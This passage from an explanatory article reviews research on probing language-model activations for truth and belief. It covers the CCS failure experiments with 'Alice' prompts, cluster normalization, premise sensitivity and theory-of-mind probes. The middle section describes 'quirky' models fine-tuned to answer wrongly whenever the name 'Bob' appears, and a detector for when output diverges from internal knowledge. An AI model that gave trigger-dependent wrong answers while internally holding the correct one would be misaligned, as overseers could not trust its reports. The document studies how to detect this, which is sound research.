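A second theorem extends this to probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Given any probe and any rule, one can replace both outputs with one minus themselves wherever the probe disagrees with the rule. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). Both pairs have sums 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency term stays the same. The original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with the squared smallest distance from either output to 0 or 1, which is 0.01 for both pairs. With that correction, the altered probe has the same loss as the original and matches the rule.

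Both theorems concern probes that exist in theory. A linear probe can follow h only if the network represents h, or a feature that can stand in for it, along some direction. Representing whether a question has an even number of letters is of little use to a network, but it is useful to represent what people in the text think. The feature a probe finds therefore depends on what the network represents most prominently, which only experiments can show.

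### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: Chinchilla-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind; T5-11B; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, answering yes/no questions about a passage, and choosing the topic of a text. Besides CCS, they tried two simpler methods that also need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which the differences between pair members vary most, and k-means clustering sorts those differences into two groups. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

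They first added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each film-review prompt. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of PCA, k-means and CCS on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the random word, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs. In Chinchilla's topic task, though, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer, which was more prominent than the random word.

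The next, more realistic prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, gave the review, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" in one member of the contrast pair and "I think it is negative" in the other. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. The pattern was similar for most of the other combinations of model and task, and in the other layers of Chinchilla.

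A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough for CCS to pick it up in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL required several, such as "She is sure you also think it is positive." Even then, some CCS runs on that model picked up Alice's opinion and others picked up the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training made the model more robust, though they tested only one such model.

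Logistic regression trained on labels did well in all of these experiments, so a linear probe could still detect the review's sentiment when Alice disagreed with it. Farquhar and colleagues reported accuracy on the training data, which can overstate how well a probe with thousands of weights works. But Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with separate test data, and logistic regression still reached 85% accuracy.

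The labelled probe succeeds because Alice's opinion is random and agrees with the label only half the time, the same remedy as in the two-feature toy example. This result doesn't show how an ordinary truth probe, fitted to sentences that don't mention Alice, would score a review she misjudged.

It is also unclear whose opinion the unsupervised probes found. An unnamed "I" speaks the last line, right after a statement that everyone copies Alice. The probes could be tracking what Alice believes, what "I" is about to say, or just which last word is more probable.

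### Alice's opinion or a repeated word

Both members of a contrast pair contain the same sentence giving Alice's opinion, so anything that depends only on that sentence cancels when a probe compares them. The probe can recover her opinion only from something that differs between the two, such as whether the last word agrees with her opinion.

Suppose the network computes a feature that is +1 if the last word matches Alice's word and −1 if it doesn't. In the versions that end in "positive", this feature is +1 when Alice says positive and −1 when she says negative. In the versions that end in "negative", the signs are reversed. The two members of every pair therefore get opposite values, which is what CCS rewards. The normalization step doesn't remove this feature, because Alice says each word half the time, so the feature averages zero in both sets of versions.

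Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they don't know whether the probe tracks Alice's beliefs, because a feature that only marks whether the two words are identical fits the results equally well. Detecting a repeated word is much simpler for a language model than modelling Alice's beliefs.

A control would have to test whether the probe detects the word or the opinion. One could fit the probe to the original prompts and then apply it, without refitting, to prompts that describe Alice differently. The table shows the probe's expected output for the review under each of three explanations.

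| What the prompt says about Alice | The probe matches words | The probe tracks Alice's belief | The probe tracks what her opinion is evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert, "thinks it is positive" | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| An expert, "doubts that it is positive" | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| An expert, "loved every minute" | No prediction | Positive | Positive |
| Always wrong, "thinks it is positive" | Positive | Positive | Negative |

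Of the two examples, only the one in which Alice is always wrong helps decide whether a probe tracks the speaker's belief or the network's own credence, because Alice's belief differs from the conclusion a sensible reader would draw from it. The example in which Alice doubts a claim tests whether the probe tracks belief or just matches words.

### An Alice who avoids the word "company"

In another experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about, and the prompt began with three examples that Alice had answered. In the modified version, she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies.

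On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, although only their random starting weights set them apart from the other half. The same probes did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic throughout. The probes for T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with and without the biased examples, while those for T5-11B seemed to have learned only whether a text was about a company.

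Word matching can't explain the Chinchilla result, because the prompt never states Alice's view, so the last word has nothing to match. But the result isn't good evidence that the probes track belief either. The examples in the prompt explain that Alice gives the other answer "to avoid saying Company" even when the text is about a company. She apparently knows the right topic and refuses to name it, so a probe that tracked her beliefs would have given the correct answer. The probes that went wrong were tracking what she says, or which continuation was more probable.

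Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe followed Alice, and PCA was 100% accurate on the company texts even with the biased examples. The biased examples did change the models' own answers, cutting direct accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39% for Mistral and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. So in Mistral, the most prominent direction in the activations followed the correct topic while the output followed Alice. Laurito and colleagues think Chinchilla probably gave a different result because of its size, with 70 billion parameters allowing it to represent Alice's bias more clearly.

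### How many believers a network represents

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns's view that a network computes only a few truth-like features for an ordinary sentence. They argue that a network can represent a very large number of features, and that features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help it predict internet text.

They also doubt that stricter consistency rules would help. A coherent person's beliefs obey the laws of probability too, so a feature that represents that person's beliefs would pass any such test. The existing consistency rule also seemed to have little effect in their experiments. CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA does not use consistency.

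The main question is how many of these features are active at once. Burns's estimate excluded people mentioned in the prompt, so the experiments with Alice don't test it. They show that a mentioned character's answers can become prominent, but not how many believers a network represents when the prompt mentions nobody. Finding a direction for, say, what astrologers think in activations for plain sentences about the planets would support Farquhar and colleagues. A network with room for thousands of such features might still compute only those relevant to the text it is processing.

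### Removing the distraction by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalization. They average the two activations of each contrast pair, cluster the averages, and then normalize the "positive" and "negative" versions separately within each cluster. Averaging cancels any feature that has opposite values in the two activations, including whether the answer is correct, so the clusters reflect what the two versions share, such as the sentence about Alice.

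Among the prompts in which Alice says "positive", the word-matching feature is +1 in every version that ends in "positive" and −1 in every version that ends in "negative". Subtracting each version's average within this group therefore removes the feature completely. The subtraction doesn't affect the correct answer, because the group has as many positive reviews as negative ones and the correct answer's average is already zero in each version. If Alice were right 90% of the time, the subtraction would also remove 64% of the variance that belongs to the correct answer, making it harder to detect with a probe.

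The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, in percent correct. The last four rows come from a set of true and false claims, some of them common misconceptions. In one condition, Laurito and colleagues used only a question about each claim. In the other, they added the instructions to the careful "Professor Smith" that Lin and colleagues had written for TruthfulQA.

| Prompt | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Logistic regression with labels |
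|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Reviews with a random word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, bare question | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| Claims, Professor Smith | CCS | 76 | 76 | 81 |
| Claims, bare question | PCA | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Claims, Professor Smith | PCA | 79 | 79 | 81 |

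The repair works well when the distraction is random words, and it helps CCS when the distraction is Alice's opinion. Even without the repair, her opinion was less of a problem for Mistral than for Chinchilla in the original experiment, because only a few of Mistral's CCS probes followed it. It distracted most of the other models that Laurito and colleagues tested, but again less than it distracted Chinchilla.

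Cluster normalization does not change the effect of the Professor Smith prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had found the same effect in Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, where the prompt made the unsupervised probes more accurate. They argued that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such instructions. The character may not matter much, because a prompt with the same instructions and no professor also improved Chinchilla's probes, and on Mistral it gave PCA the same 79% as the professor prompt. Logistic regression scored 81% with all three prompts, so the instructions seem to change how prominent the correct answer is in the activations without affecting how well a labelled probe can find it.

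Laurito and colleagues state that their method doesn't separate a network's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates. The example of the Alice who avoids companies shows why. If the clusters separated company texts from the rest, the correct answer within the company cluster would be "Choice 1" half the time, and Alice's answer would always be the opposite of the correct one. Both answers would average zero, so normalization would remove neither.

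### When the text asserts something without naming anyone

Most assertions in ordinary text are not attributed to a named speaker. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a truth probe's score for one sentence, the hypothesis, depends on an earlier sentence, the premise. The score might rise because the premise is stated in the text, or it might depend on how strongly the network itself believes the premise, regardless of how the text presents it.

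Some of their prompts came from school science questions, such as which month has the shortest days in New York. The premise line was, for example, 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York." is correct', and a second version ended in "incorrect". The hypothesis line then called one of the possible answers correct or incorrect. Other prompts described a picture that the model could not see. The researchers also ran versions with no premise, an unrelated premise, and a premise of random letters.

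They compared the two possibilities by where a denied premise puts the hypothesis. Take a scale on which the hypothesis scores 0 with no premise and 1 after an affirmed premise, and let x be its score after the same premise is called incorrect. If the network goes by what the text asserts, x should be 0 or less, because a denied reason gives no support. If the network goes by its own view of the premise, x should be 1, because the words "correct" and "incorrect" make no difference. The researchers defined an error score for each possibility:

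assertion error = x if x is above 0, otherwise 0

own-view error = |1 − x|

For any x between 0 and 1, the two errors add up to 1, so no probe can bring both to 0. The table gives the results for difference-of-means probes on Llama2-7b. The middle columns show the average probability that the probe gave to the hypothesis, which was about 0.5 with no premise.

| Prompts and how the probe was fitted | Supporting premise affirmed | Supporting premise denied | Contradicting premise affirmed | Contradicting premise denied | Assertion error | Own-view error |
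|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science, with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Pictures, without premises | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Pictures, with premises | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

On the science questions, a premise lost nearly all of its effect on the probe's score when the text called it incorrect. The network had probably learned many of these facts in training and could have judged the premises itself, yet the score depended on what the text asserted. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the probe measures only how strongly the network itself believes a statement.

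In the picture prompts, by contrast, a denied description counted almost as much as an affirmed one. It seems more likely that the probe responded to the content of the description and gave little weight to the word "incorrect" than that it tracked the network's own belief, because the network has no access to the picture and so has hardly any basis for a belief about it. These data also have a known flaw, since the answer can often be guessed from the hypothesis alone. One probe that showed no sensitivity to the premise was still 63% accurate.

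Much of the probes' sensitivity to context was unrelated to logic. For the science probe fitted without premises, a premise of random letters moved the score 68% as much as the relevant premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it 79% as much. Fitting with premises lowered these figures to 51% and 61%, but sound reasoning would give zero for both.

Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B before and after instruction training. The later layers of the instruction-tuned version depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. They suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation. But Alice's opinion affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than its base model. The two results may be compatible, since a chat model has more reason to accept what a user sets out as given than to repeat a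 third party's opinion of a text it can read, but the models and prompts differ too much to tell.

In their last experiment, the researchers shifted Llama2-13b's activations for an affirmed premise toward "false" along the truth direction. They did this in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They then used the same direction to estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true. This probability fell by at most about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise, and rose for hypotheses that contradicted it.

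The network therefore uses a premise's position along this direction when it evaluates later sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether that position represents how strongly the network believes the premise or how strongly the writer endorses it, because lowering either should weaken a conclusion that depends on the premise. Schouten and colleagues left named people out of their prompts to reduce the risk of picking up someone else's beliefs, but the probe could still pick up the beliefs of the unnamed author who marks statements correct and incorrect.

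### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

A prompt can change a truth direction without asserting anything. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) added "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. They fitted logistic regression probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, with and without the added words.

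In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction for simple statements about cities was almost perpendicular at many layers to the direction for the same statements with a question asking for a judgment. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change seems to come from asking for a judgment. Probes fitted to the bare statements were also less accurate at some layers on prompts that included the question.

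Adding the question to the prompt helped some probes generalize. A probe fitted to two-step sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" transferred weakly to facts about cities when the model only read the statements, but its average AUROC on those facts was 0.96 when the prompt included the question. Even with the question, probes did poorly on harder tasks, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

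A probe's results also depend on the layer it reads. Using layer 12 of a similar model, Bürger and colleagues separated a general truth direction from one that reverses for negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. A probe fitted to affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 therefore ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12 each direction accounts for about a third of the variance, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. The pair of directions that Bürger and colleagues found therefore seems to reflect one stage in the network's processing rather than a fixed structure.

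The question may have an effect because the network evaluates a statement more thoroughly when it has to. Alternatively, the network may already be preparing its reply at "Answer:", so the probe reads what the assistant is about to say. To check whether the final token was responsible, Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop and got consistent results. But this version still leads the model to answer, so it doesn't rule out the second explanation. Comparing the probes with the models' replies, especially where a model answers wrongly, would help distinguish these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues left the models' outputs to future work.

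## Whether the network keeps the facts apart from a speaker's belief

A network can still hold the correct answer when a probe follows Alice's opinion. Probes trained on labelled examples recovered that answer in the film-review experiments and in the small arithmetic network that Joshi and colleagues trained. To test for this in larger models, some researchers train a model to answer wrongly for one named character and then search its activations for the right answer. Others use stories in which a character misses an event that the reader knows about.

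### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions about subjects such as arithmetic, geography, book authors and product reviews. In each set, Bob follows a simple rule that produces somewhat plausible mistakes. For addition problems, he accepts an answer only if it is the true sum with its first digit increased by one, so he rejects 37 + 15 = 52 and accepts 37 + 15 = 62. For geography questions, he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

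The researchers trained eight base models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each set, which gave 96 models. They used LoRA to disturb the network as little as possible, since it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them.

They then fitted linear probes to prompts containing Alice and applied them, without refitting, to prompts containing Bob. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer, Alice's answer and the model's output all agree, so the labels don't determine which of the three a probe learns. On Bob's prompts, the model's output follows Bob's rule, so a probe that had learned to predict the output would give Bob's answers, while one that had learned the correct answer would still give the correct answer.

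The study compared seven kinds of probe. Three read the last token of the prompt: logistic regression, the difference of means, and linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference of means for the covariance of the activations. The other four read contrast pairs: CCS, a PCA method, and versions of logistic regression and the difference of means that use labels and take both activations of a pair as input.

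### How much of the correct answer the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues measured success as

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to the final layer on Alice's prompts with correct labels. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the correct answers, of a probe fitted to the final layer on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels. A share of 100% means that the probe does as well on Bob's prompts as the ceiling probe does on Alice's, and 0% means that it does no better than the probe fitted with Bob's labels.

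The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the average floor AUROC of 0.53 and the average ceiling of 0.89, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. In a harder test, the researchers fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can label only the questions they can check. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87.

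| Question | What Bob goes by | Share recovered, all questions | Share recovered, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the city in the Northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero | 91% | 92% |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Whether it appears in the accompanying passage | 77% | 40% |
| Is the review positive? | Whether it contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% | 92% |
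| Does one sentence imply the other? | Whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" | 98% | 86% |
| Is the sum right? | Whether it is the true sum with the first digit raised | 92% | 81% |
| Is the difference right? | Whether it is the true difference with the first digit raised | 94% | 49% |
| Average over question sets | | 89% | 75% |

Fine-tuning barely taught the models Bob's errors about capital cities and book authors. The floor and ceiling are nearly equal for those sets, so the recovered share is mostly noise.

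The probes' results depended heavily on the layer. Early layers contained little information about the answer. Probes fitted to middle layers usually gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes fitted to later layers sometimes switched to the model's output. To choose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, the researchers took the earliest one whose AUROC on Alice's held-out questions covered at least 95% of the distance from chance (0.5) to the best layer's AUROC. If the best layer reached 0.90, for example, the earliest layer at 0.88 or above would be chosen.

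The later layers still held the correct answer. A probe fitted to Bob's prompts with correct labels reached an AUROC of about 0.86 in the final layer on hard questions, almost the same as on Alice's prompts. The final layer therefore held both the correct answer and the wrong one the model was about to give. A probe fitted to Alice's prompts, where the two answers are the same, could pick up either.

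### What the Bob experiments leave open

In the five arithmetic sets, the network may keep the correct answer because Bob's rule requires it. To decide whether 62 is the true sum of 37 and 15 with its first digit raised, the network more or less has to work out 52. The character's name also comes after the equation in these sets, so the network reads the equation before it can tell whose answer to give. Neither explanation works for the set about whether one sentence implies another. There the name comes first and Bob needs only to spot a word like "not", yet the best probe recovered 98% of the gap.

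Fine-tuning is a more serious limitation. The models learned the facts in pre-training and later learned, through a small adjustment, to answer differently for Bob. A network learns about a real flat-earther's beliefs during pre-training, along with everything else. Mallen and colleagues accept that their fine-tuning probably overwrote some natural circuitry and that Bob's rule did not compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. They also think it implausible that a network represents what Jennifer Aniston knows in most contexts where she doesn't appear.

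The wording of the prompts also affected the result. On Mistral 7B, the average share recovered in the easy-to-hard test fell from 63% to 41% when the researchers used ten or more templates for each set instead of one. Ending every template with a question about whether the statement was factually correct raised the share to 61%. This fits Poulis and colleagues' finding that asking for a judgment changes the truth direction.

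The design can't separate the network's credence from Alice's belief, because Alice is always right. Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses before they ran the experiments. The network might represent each character's answers only when that character is present, or it might represent every character's answers all the time. The third, which they called the "chameleon" hypothesis, was that the network might always represent the truth, or the view of some typical persona, and adjust its output to suit the character in the prompt. The results count against the first hypothesis, but a probe that tracked the truth would have scored the same as one that tracked a reliable typical persona. One could separate Alice's belief from the network's earlier credence by giving Alice some errors, such as a few wrong capitals, and checking whether a probe fitted to other questions reproduces them.

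In the reverse transfer, probes fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts did not switch to Alice's answers when applied to Alice's prompts. This suggests that Bob's answers are readable when he is absent. It doesn't follow that the network stores anything about Bob, because whether a sentence contains "not" is a feature of the text that a language model would represent anyway.

The methods without labels recovered more of the gap when the researchers fitted them only to Alice's easy questions. CCS fitted this way rarely followed the output, and it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. It recovered only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's. The same change reduced the PCA method's recovery from 54% to 36%. These results fit Farquhar and colleagues' theorems, because consistency doesn't favour the speaker who is right when speakers in the data disagree.

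The probe can be useful even if we don't know whose belief it reads. Mallen and colleagues fed its scores from all layers into a detector that measured how far a prompt's scores lay from those of Alice's easy questions. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. It was probably responding at least partly to the difference in the models' behaviour for the two characters, and not just to the name "Bob", because it did worse on questions about capitals, authors and science, where the models behaved similarly for both.

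### A character who misses an event

Stories about ignorant characters avoid the fine-tuning problem, because the model has learned from ordinary text that people can be wrong about things they didn't see. Psychologists use such stories to test children's theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used these stories in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* to look for two beliefs inside one network.

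In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in another. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story. Each statement has one label from Noor's point of view and another from that of an all-knowing observer, whom the paper calls the oracle.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | Observer's label | Noor's label |
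|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | True | True |
| Yes | Oat milk | False | False |
| No | Almond milk | True | False |
| No | Oat milk | False | True |

The researchers ran these texts through Mistral-7B-Instruct and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they fitted one logistic regression probe to the observer's labels and another to the character's.

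Many attention heads predicted the observer's verdict, the best with 97.8% accuracy. Most heads predicted the character's verdict no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers did clearly better, the best with 78.3% accuracy. Both figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

The 78.3% is more informative than it looks, because a probe can't get there by combining two simpler signals. Let o be +1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false, and let e be +1 if the character saw the event and −1 if not. The character's verdict is then the product o·e. If a head stored only o and e, along separate directions, a linear probe on it would compute

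score = α·o + β·e + c

The score matches the character's verdict only if it is positive when o and e are both +1 or both −1, and negative when they differ. The two scores that must be positive add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two that must be negative also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, so a head on which the probe succeeds must contain something close to the finished verdict from the character's point of view.

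### The joint probe and the steering results

Zhu and colleagues also fitted a single probe to sort statements into four classes, one for each combination of the two labels. The probe on the best head reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They concluded that some heads encode the two beliefs jointly and represent whether the observer and the character agree.

The joint probe adds little evidence that the network works out what the character believes; that evidence comes from the separate probe for the character. Each combination of the two labels corresponds to one combination of o and e. A four-way probe can score each class by how well o and e match it, so it could sort all four classes perfectly even if the head stored only whether the statement is true and whether the character saw the event.

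The researchers then steered the 16 most informative heads along several directions and asked the model what the character believed. Before steering, Mistral answered 95% of the questions correctly when the character had seen the event but only 33% when the character had missed it. When the character had missed it, the model usually said the character believed what was actually true. The researchers ran the same test on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a separate column for stories where the model answered both versions correctly.

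| Direction | Mistral, event seen | Mistral, event missed | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, event seen | DeepSeek, event missed | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character thinks it is true" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "the observer thinks it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
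| Towards "the character thinks it is true and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering only towards the character's belief changed almost nothing, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the observer's much stronger signal overpowered it. The combined direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on missed events and nearly doubled the share of stories it got right in both versions. DeepSeek also improved on missed events, but it got worse on seen ones, and the share it got right in both versions did not change. The direction seems to have shifted DeepSeek's bias without making it better at tracking who knows what.

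The combined class also consists of exactly those statements that are false in a story where the character missed the event. Its direction could largely represent "this character missed something", which would explain why correct answers increased on missed events and decreased on seen ones. The direction still raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0% on ToMi, a test with differently written stories, and left scores on a general-knowledge test unchanged.

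### Whether the observer is the network itself

The paper's title refers to the beliefs of "self", and Zhu and colleagues interpret the observer's signal as the model's own belief, given all the information in the story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly interprets the result as a distinction between the model's belief as an omniscient reader and the character's belief.

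The network's only information about Noor's pitcher comes from the narrator, so the observer's labels record what is true according to the narrator. A network that only kept track of the narrator's claims, with no view of its own, would produce the same probe results, so the experiment can't show that the network represents the facts separately from those claims. The narrator also mentions the true contents last in Noor's story, and a probe could partly rely on that order.

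A story that contradicts what the network learned in training would distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose the narrator states that the Moon turned into cheese overnight and that Noor slept through it. Noor still thinks the Moon is rock, and so would the network if it went by its training. A probe that read the network's credence would classify "The Moon is rock" as true, whereas one that read the narrator's viewpoint would classify it as false. The stories about milk and mangoes don't contradict the network's training in this way.

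Schouten and colleagues' results on science questions also suggest that the probe tracks the narrator's view, since its output depended mostly on what the text asserted. The "self" in the title is therefore best understood as the point of view of someone who accepts the story. That view may match the network's own estimate when the story is the only information available.

### How robust the separation is

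The observer's belief is represented more stably than the character's. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to models of different sizes and kinds of training, with control tasks to check that the probes weren't merely exploiting the large number of dimensions. The representations improved with model size and fine-tuning. When the prompt was reworded, the representation of the observer's belief stayed fairly stable, while that of the character's belief was sensitive even to changes that should make no difference.

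Models' answers show similar weaknesses. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested the Olmo2 and Pythia models at several stages of training, using stories in which one character always knows where an object is and the other may not. The models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the question contained the word "thinks", even if the character knew the truth. When asked about the character who always knows, the 13-billion-parameter Olmo2 model still gave answers that shifted with what the other character knew and with words such as "thinks". So a model can represent two points of view in its activations and still mix them up in its answers.

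### How a network looks up a belief

A probe can show that information is present but not how the network uses it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about characters' beliefs. In the stories it uses, two characters each fill a different container, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The correct answer is "unknown" if that character had no way of knowing.

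The network first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word for a drink, it stores the marks of the matching character and container. It then combines the marks of the character and container in the question and uses them to find the drink that has the same pair stored with it. It retrieves only that drink's own mark, "first" or "second", and a few layers later uses this mark to fetch the word.

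The researchers tested these steps by copying the activation at the last token from one run into another. In the run they copied into, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. The run they copied from used a story with new drinks in a different order, and the answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied the activation after layer 56, the model answered "tea", but when they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the "coffee" story. Neither run alone would have given that answer, so those layers must hold a pointer to the first drink and not the drink itself. The effect was consistent across 80 cases.

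If the text says that one character can watch the other, the network also encodes this relation. It later uses that encoding to take the observed character's actions into account when answering about the watching character. Copying the relevant activations from a story where one character can watch the other into one without that statement changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

On this account, the network stores who did what and who could see it, and works out a character's belief only when a question requires it. The main stories test ignorance more than false belief, though, because a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't. The network therefore never has to represent a character's wrong answer alongside the right one.

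### One place for the value and another for the viewpoint

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides the strongest test of that harder case. Its prompts state both the belief and the fact, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each prompt then ends with an unfinished sentence about what Anna thinks, what is in fact the case, or just the cup.

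Several controls guard against surface cues. Both colours always appear, and the order of the two clauses is random, so copying the only colour or repeating the last one doesn't work. The base models needed a few worked examples in the prompt to answer about reality, and the researchers wrote these with different verbs and sentence patterns so the models couldn't learn a copying rule from them.

The researchers looked for a small set of directions that controls the model's answer when they copy that part of the activation from another run. They fitted one set to questions about the character's belief, and it controlled which colour the model gave. The same set controlled answers about reality 87% to 95% as strongly in models from three families. The network therefore seems to keep the colour in a general-purpose slot, without marking whether it is someone's belief or a fact.

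A different part of the activation, at the last token of the question, selects the viewpoint. To isolate it, Steele and colleagues copied a component from a prompt about another object in another colour. In every case, the answer switched between Anna's colour and the true colour of the original cup. It was never the other prompt's colour, which the model would have given if the component had carried a colour. The components for belief and reality were nearly perpendicular, and applying the wrong one recovered at most 16% of the effect in the main tests.

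They also removed the component from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the network relies on the component when it answers normally.

Steele and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the activation at the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it distinguished belief clauses from reality clauses perfectly in 28 layers. But the directions that control the answer at that word did not distinguish the two. So a probe can detect information in a place where the network doesn't use it for the task.

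When the final sentence began "The cup is", without naming a viewpoint, the models gave the true colour in 75% to 100% of cases. They seem to describe reality by default, and a belief only when the prompt signals it. This matches the much stronger observer signal in Mistral.

The evidence still comes from a few sentence patterns, mostly about colours. Models showed the ability only once they reached somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the researchers' accuracy threshold on only one of five samples, while the 14-billion-parameter version met it on all five. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these internal states count as beliefs. As with Noor's pitcher, "reality" here means what is true according to the text, since a network can't have learned the colour of Anna's cup in training.

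### What a probe learns where the two beliefs agree

As in the two-feature example, a truth probe fitted on statements where the facts and the speaker's belief agree would measure a mixture of the two. Each would be weighted by how strongly the network represents it at the layer and word the probe reads.

The accuracies in Mistral give a rough idea of the likely mixture. Suppose a single activation contained both verdicts in perpendicular directions, with equal bell-shaped noise, and that each was as easy to read as in the best head for it. An accuracy of 97.8% puts the true and false averages about 2.01 standard deviations from the dividing line, and 78.3% puts them about 0.78 away. On the 0-to-1 scale from that example, a difference-of-means probe would give a falsehood that the character believes a score of

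0.78² / (2.01² + 0.78²) ≈ 0.13

The probe would still classify the statement as false, but would score it slightly higher than a falsehood nobody believes. This is only an illustration, since the two accuracies come from different heads and a truth probe usually reads a whole layer. Fitting a probe only to stories in which the character saw the event, then applying it to those in which the character missed it, would give the real figure. Zhu and colleagues fitted their probes to both kinds of story together, which shows what the activations contain but not whether a probe would learn the facts or the character's belief by default.

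In the models trained on Alice and Bob, probes on later layers sometimes followed the wrong answer the model was about to give instead of the correct one. A researcher who picks the layer where a probe is most accurate on ordinary sentences may therefore pick one where it partly follows the model's output.

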